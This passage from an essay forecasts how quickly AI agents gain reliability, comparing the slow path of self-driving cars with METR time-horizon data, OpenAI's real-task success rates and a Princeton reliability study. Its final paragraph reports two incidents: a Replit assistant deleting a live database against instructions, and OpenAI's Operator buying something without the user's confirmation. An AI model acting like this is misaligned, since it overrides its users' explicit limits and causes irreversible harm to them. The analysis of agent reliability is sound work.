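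But Karpathy thinks software can be as unforgiving as driving, because one security flaw can expose the personal data of millions of people. For comparison, Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles, or every seven years. Suppose an agent also makes one mistake per seven years of human work, but works ten times as fast as a person and runs day and night. It would get through seven working years in about two months, and a fleet of 10,000 of these agents would make a mistake about every nine minutes.

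### Whether driverless cars have arrived

Karpathy also objected to Patel's premise that self-driving had taken a decade, because he thinks it isn't finished. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself in 1986. By Karpathy's standard, the technology will have arrived when people no longer need a driving licence. In 2025 he considered the robotaxi fleets tiny and uneconomical, and suspected that remote staff did more than passengers realised.

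The first of these complaints is weaker now that Waymo's weekly mileage has roughly doubled in a year. The complaint about remote staff also looks overstated, because each Waymo helper serves dozens of cars, although the San Francisco power cut showed that the fleet could still depend heavily on them. Despite the growth, it is still unclear whether the service covers its costs, and the year's recalls show that the cars still mishandle ordinary features of American roads.

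Self-driving is still unfinished, so as a precedent for agents it gives only a minimum for how long full dependability takes. It also shows that a service can be useful, and safer than human drivers on average, long before it is finished in Karpathy's sense.

### What Karpathy said next

Four months after the interview, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", adding that there were "a number of asterisks", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that he asked an agent in plain English for a video analysis dashboard, and that it worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it met and delivered a finished result. He said this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

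The change is real but narrower than the dramatic reversal that The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* presents. In October he already used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive. His estimate of a decade was for an agent that could do an employee's job. A dashboard that its owner can inspect is still close to a demonstration, and the march of nines begins after demonstrations succeed.

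*Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes a later talk in which Karpathy said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the model. Like a falling disengagement count, this may only mean that he intervenes less, and he also said that he came to trust the model more and more.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's measurements give a firmer basis for a forecast. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the results with a curve that falls from likely success on short tasks to likely failure on long ones. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those rates of success. Both measure how difficult a task the agent can manage,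 in human working time, not how long it can safely run alone.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

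The two horizons are enough to sketch the rest of the curve. METR's type of curve makes the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall steadily as tasks get longer. The odds are 1 at 50% and 4 at 80%. Taking 16 hours and four hours as the two points, a task four times shorter has four times the odds, so

odds of success = 16 hours ÷ task length

| Success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
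|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 99% | About 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1 minute |

The last three rows extend the curve beyond the horizons METR reports. METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the table illustrates how a model can manage two days' work half the time but be dependable only for jobs of a few minutes.

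The curve also moves. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. If the whole curve shifts at four months per doubling, the odds of success on any given task double every four months and rise tenfold in about 13 months, which adds one nine at high reliability. Reliability would then improve nine by nine, as Karpathy describes, but at a faster pace. A four-hour task that succeeded 80% of the time in early 2026 would reach 99.9% about two years and eight months later, and 99.999% in just under five years.

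METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is reasonable, but 80% is below even one nine (90%), and the forecast depends on whether the trend holds several nines beyond that.

### Real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update to its September figures, provides a check against real work. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success therefore rose about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold in seven months. At that rate, reliability would gain a nine every 13 to 15 months, which agrees with METR's trend.

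The success rate on real work is much lower, though. By the formula above, Mythos Preview would succeed on about 84% of METR's three-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of real tasks of similar length. Their results varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the project well could be much faster.

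Naam estimates that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, is about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

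How long agents will take to become dependable depends largely on how this disagreement is resolved. If success rates on short, easy tasks improve as fast as those on hard ones, agents will gain a nine of reliability about once a year. If the gains come mainly on hard tasks while agents keep failing occasionally on easy ones, the headline time horizon can double several times without agents gaining a nine on any kind of task. Naam's evidence is closer to the question because it concerns real work at the more reliable end, but it covers four months at one company and relies on his own adjustment.

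Another reason for caution is that progress has been fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily by rewarding correct answers, which works for code and mathematics but is harder when success is vague or takes months to appear. A decade therefore looks too long for software tasks that a program can check, but it could be about right for unattended work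 that depends on judgement.

### Does reliability keep pace with ability?

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer could safely hand over the first group if somebody could identify it. But six successes in six attempts are weak evidence that an agent is reliable on a particular task, because an agent that fails 39% of the time would still succeed on all six about 5% of the time.

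*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The Princeton researchers used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, then again with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats. They scored consistency, robustness and predictability, and reported safety separately so that rare disasters wouldn't be obscured by a good average.

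Their score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 tasks and always fails on 20, while another succeeds in four runs out of five on all 100. Both have a success rate of 80%. The first scores 1 and the second 0.36, the lowest score possible at that success rate. People can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent. With the second, any task might be the one that goes wrong.

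Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool failures, but many had trouble when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

Recent models did break far fewer rules in the airline tasks, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence also matched their success rates more closely, but that alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. An agent that claims 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check. On GAIA, models hadn't clearly become better at separating good answers from bad, and some of the newest had become worse.

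Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited by its use of two benchmarks, one surrounding program for each, and a language model to judge safety. The study also can't fully separate reliability from ability, because of how it calculates consistency. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time must score at least 0.81 for consistency, since it fails too rarely for its results to vary much between runs. Consistency scores therefore can't stay flat if success rates keep rising towards 100%. For now, the results support Karpathy's view that a better demonstration does not make an equally better product.

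### Why agents may take a different path

People tolerate more errors from an agent whose work they check. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output. They add that an agent which fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Passengers would not accept a driverless taxi that failed that often. Agents can therefore spread widely at 90% reliability, as long as people remain able to review their work competently. Karpathy wrote that his ability to write code by hand was slowly fading, although he thinks reviewing is a separate skill.

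Testing agents is also much faster than testing cars. METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs behind one of its measurements should take about a day, or a week or two with repairs and checks for cheating, whereas RAND's hundred cars needed 12.5 years. Fast trials help most with failures that a test can provoke, and much less with those that depend on a customer's unwritten habits.

Faster updates are a smaller advantage than they seem, since Waymo already corrects its whole fleet in two weeks. The larger difference may be how quickly developers can produce the next improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the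 use of AI in the work. Karpathy holds that each nine of reliability takes a constant amount of work, so doubling the pace of work would halve the time per nine. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending explains much of the acceleration.

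Hardware and regulation caused delays for driverless cars that agents mostly avoid. Waymo needs vehicles and permits to expand, whereas an agent's developer can add a tool or a million users without outside approval. Karpathy still expects agents to face social obstacles, such as lawsuits, insurance terms and an equivalent of the traffic cones that people have put on robotaxis.

Because AI agents don't need permits, companies can also skip a delay that protected the public. Waymo tested with trained drivers for years before it carried passengers without them, whereas companies release agents before the agents reach the first few nines of reliability. Customers then find the failures, usually without a test driver's training and sometimes without knowing that they are testing. Rabanser and colleagues list some of these failures. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live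 database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.
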